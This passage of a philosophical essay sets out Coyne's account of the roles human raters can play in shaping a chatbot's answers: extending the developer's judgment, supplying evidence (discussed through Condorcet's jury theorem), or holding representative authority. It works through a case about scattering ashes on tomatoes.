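Coyne argues that developers have not decided what role raters should play. A rater may extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as a representative of the public. The unexplained choice about the tomatoes counts differently in each role.

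If the rater is extending the developer's judgment, the only question is what the developer would have chosen. Coyne says that a developer who disagrees with the rater has no reason to keep her choice. A rationale would help, since it could show whether she misread the guidelines or noticed something the developer would also care about. If she can't explain her choice, the developer can still read the two answers and decide. If the developer has the same reaction and can't explain it either, her choice was correct, because her role was only to match the developer's judgment. This makes responsibility clear, as Coyne notes, but it leaves a few people at a company to decide what everybody's chatbot says about the dead.

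If she is there to provide evidence, whether she needs to give reasons depends on what the evidence is about. If the developer wants to find out what the community thinks of using ashes this way, she doesn't need to give any, just as she wouldn't in an opinion poll. The developer needs a representative sample and should record how the raters split, because disagreement within the community is part of what the developer is trying to measure.

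Her choice may instead be evidence about whether the man really did something wrong, in which case the developer needs to know how reliable she is. Adding raters helps only under certain conditions, which are set out in Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 raters each have a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer for ashes and tomatoes, and people who grew up with the same taboo won't make independent errors. The developer can check whether raters give the same answer weeks later and whether irrelevant details sway them. Passing those checks would rule out some kinds of unreliability, but not an error that a whole society makes consistently.

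Some people would say that there is no fact here for a rater to be right about. Coyne thinks the evidence role doesn't fit questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard settles. People dispute whether the question about the tomatoes is one of these. Singer would presumably say that reason can settle it in the man's favor, while a defender of tacit moral knowledge might say that the rater already knows the answer.

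In the authority role, a choice can count because of who made it. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature that can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A vote needs no rationale, so a rater's choice can count even if she gives no reason for it. But she has authority only as part of a group that the developer has drawn at random from the public or made representative in some other way, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by the result. A pool of contractors who passed a hiring test doesn't qualify. Coyne warns that a company could describe its raters as representatives while keeping control of the outcome, and so appear to share responsibility that it still has.

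This authority has limits. Coyne says the raters' view of a value such as harmfulness must still be reasonable, which is hard to judge when a vote is unexplained. If raters marked down advice to an interracial couple and couldn't say why, few people would want their votes to count, however carefully the developer had drawn the sample. The developer could exclude certain results in advance, but that requires principles, and somebody has to justify them to the people whose votes they exclude.

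Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions. Developers can decide on tone themselves, look for evidence about medical doses, and give the public authority over political controversies. A question about offensiveness calls for evidence of what the community thinks. The man's question could be treated as one about offensiveness or as a political controversy. If the developer treats it as one about offensiveness, the chatbot could truthfully tell him that what he did would upset many people, without calling it wrong. He may find that evasive, because he asked whether he had done wrong.

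The developer also currently decides which role each question is assigned to. A skeptic could say this makes the raters' authority an illusion. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and let them make their own decisions, and that developers could do the same. The comparison is fair only if the developer abides by decisions it dislikes, such as a representative panel's vote against the tomatoes that nobody on the panel can explain.
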